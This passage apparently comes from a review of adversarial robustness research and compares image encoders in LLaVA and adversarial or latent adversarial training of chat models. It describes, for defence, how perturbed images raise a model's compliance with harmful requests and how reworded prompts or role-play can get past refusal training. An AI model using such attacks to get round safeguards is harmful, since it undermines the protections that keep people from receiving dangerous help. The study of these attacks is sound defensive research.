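The models in this comparison differed in both size and data. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) removed the size difference in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They put several image encoders into LLaVA, including a ViT-L/14 from the AdvXL project that had only the web-scale adversarial pre-training. This encoder is the same size as the FARE encoder, which they retrained at the same image resolution. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then the score under a strong ensemble of attacks at 8/255.

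| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captioning (CIDEr) | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6% / 0.0% |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet only, ViT-B/16 | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6% / 10.1% |
| Adversarially pre-trained on web data, ViT-L/14 | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% |

Size therefore does not explain the gap. Adversarial training from the start is also unlikely to be enough by itself, because the ImageNet-only encoder did worse than FARE, though it was also smaller. The two successful projects both used an enormous number and variety of attacked images.

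The training data still differ, so the comparison doesn't settle whether starting from ordinary weights limits robustness. A fair test, which nobody appears to have run, would pre-train one encoder on clean web images and another on attacked ones, then adversarially fine-tune the first on the same web images. If a few hundred million samples closed most of the gap, the weakness of TeCoA and FARE would come from ImageNet and the two-epoch limit rather than from starting with ordinary weights. Xing and colleagues' results weakly support this explanation, since AdvFLYP improved steadily with more web data.

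### Adversarial training of the chat model around the encoder

A developer can also adversarially train the chat model that uses CLIP, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. The "double" in *Double Visual Defense* refers to such a stage. The attack perturbs an image so that LLaVA predicts the wrong next word of its answer, and LLaVA learns to predict the right word despite the perturbation.

Adversarial fine-tuning failed when the image encoder was an ordinary CLIP. Wang and colleagues describe the result as "a completely crashed model". When Malik and colleagues used PGD-3 at 4/255, the clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the model had no robustness under a strong attack.

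The same training helped when the encoder was already robust. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy on questions under the strong attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and the captioning score from 41.6 to 43.5. On clean images, accuracy fell by 2.5 points and the captioning score by 4. Wang and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 and got a larger gain, from 41.1% to 52.4% on one set of questions attacked with the same budget. Clean accuracy on that set fell from 74.8% to 69.5%.

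Hua and colleagues saw a similar failure when they adversarially trained only the output layer of an ordinary network. In LLaVA too, the layers that react to the perturbation come before the ones that do most of the learning. This may not fully explain the failure, because Wang and colleagues' procedure also updates the encoder, at a twentieth of the main learning rate. A full-strength attack on an ordinary encoder also caused the collapses on Stanford Cars. Raising the perturbation budget gradually prevented those collapses, so it would be worth trying here.

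Even a robust encoder can lose some robustness at this stage. When Malik and colleagues trained the encoder along with the language model, the captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

### Perturbing the inside of a chat model

Attackers can't use gradients to make small changes to the words in a text-only chat model's prompt, as they can with the pixels in an image. They have to try many word substitutions instead, which makes adversarial training on real prompts very slow. However, the model first turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be changed slightly. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned chat models by perturbing these embeddings. Latent adversarial training perturbs the numbers in a hidden layer further inside the model.

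In both cases the objective has roughly this form:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(\theta,\,h(x)+\delta,\,y_{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x',y')\big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $h(x)$ its embeddings or hidden values, and $y_{\text{safe}}$ a refusal. The inner step searches for the perturbation that makes the refusal least likely, and the outer step changes the weights so that the model refuses despite it. The right-hand term trains the model on ordinary conversations $x'$ with useful answers $y'$, because the model could otherwise lower its loss by refusing everything. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

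This is short adversarial fine-tuning in the same sense as for images. It starts from a finished chat model, takes a few gradient steps per attack, and typically makes a few hundred weight updates, often to a small set of added weights.

A model that resists perturbed embeddings may still comply with a cleverly worded request, because most of those embeddings correspond to no text that a person could type. A role-play or a long conversation also changes the prompt far more than any small $\delta$ does. Tests therefore have to use several kinds of real prompts.

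A vision-language model protected against attacked images can still comply with harmful requests when the image is unaltered. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests together with an image. With an unaltered image, it complied with 12 using the original CLIP encoder and 13 using the robust encoder, FARE. With an image attacked at 16/255, it complied with 24 using the original CLIP and 15 using FARE, so the robust encoder prevented most of the compliance that the attack added. At 64/255, a much larger and visible change, the figures were 36 and 23.

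The LLaVA evaluations of 2025 and 2026 also show that measured robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack. With the FARE encoder, Malik and colleagues measured a captioning score of 39.0 under a single APGD attack at 8/255, but only 13.0 under the ensemble. The score of their own adversarially tuned model fell less, from 65.3 to 43.5. All these attacks altered images, and Wang and colleagues explicitly leave attacks through text to later work.

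No one appears to have compared adversarial fine-tuning of chat models with adversarial training from the start. Training a language model on perturbed text from the first step of pre-training would multiply the compute needed for the stage that already uses the most, and the results from image models are only a rough guide to how much robustness it would add.
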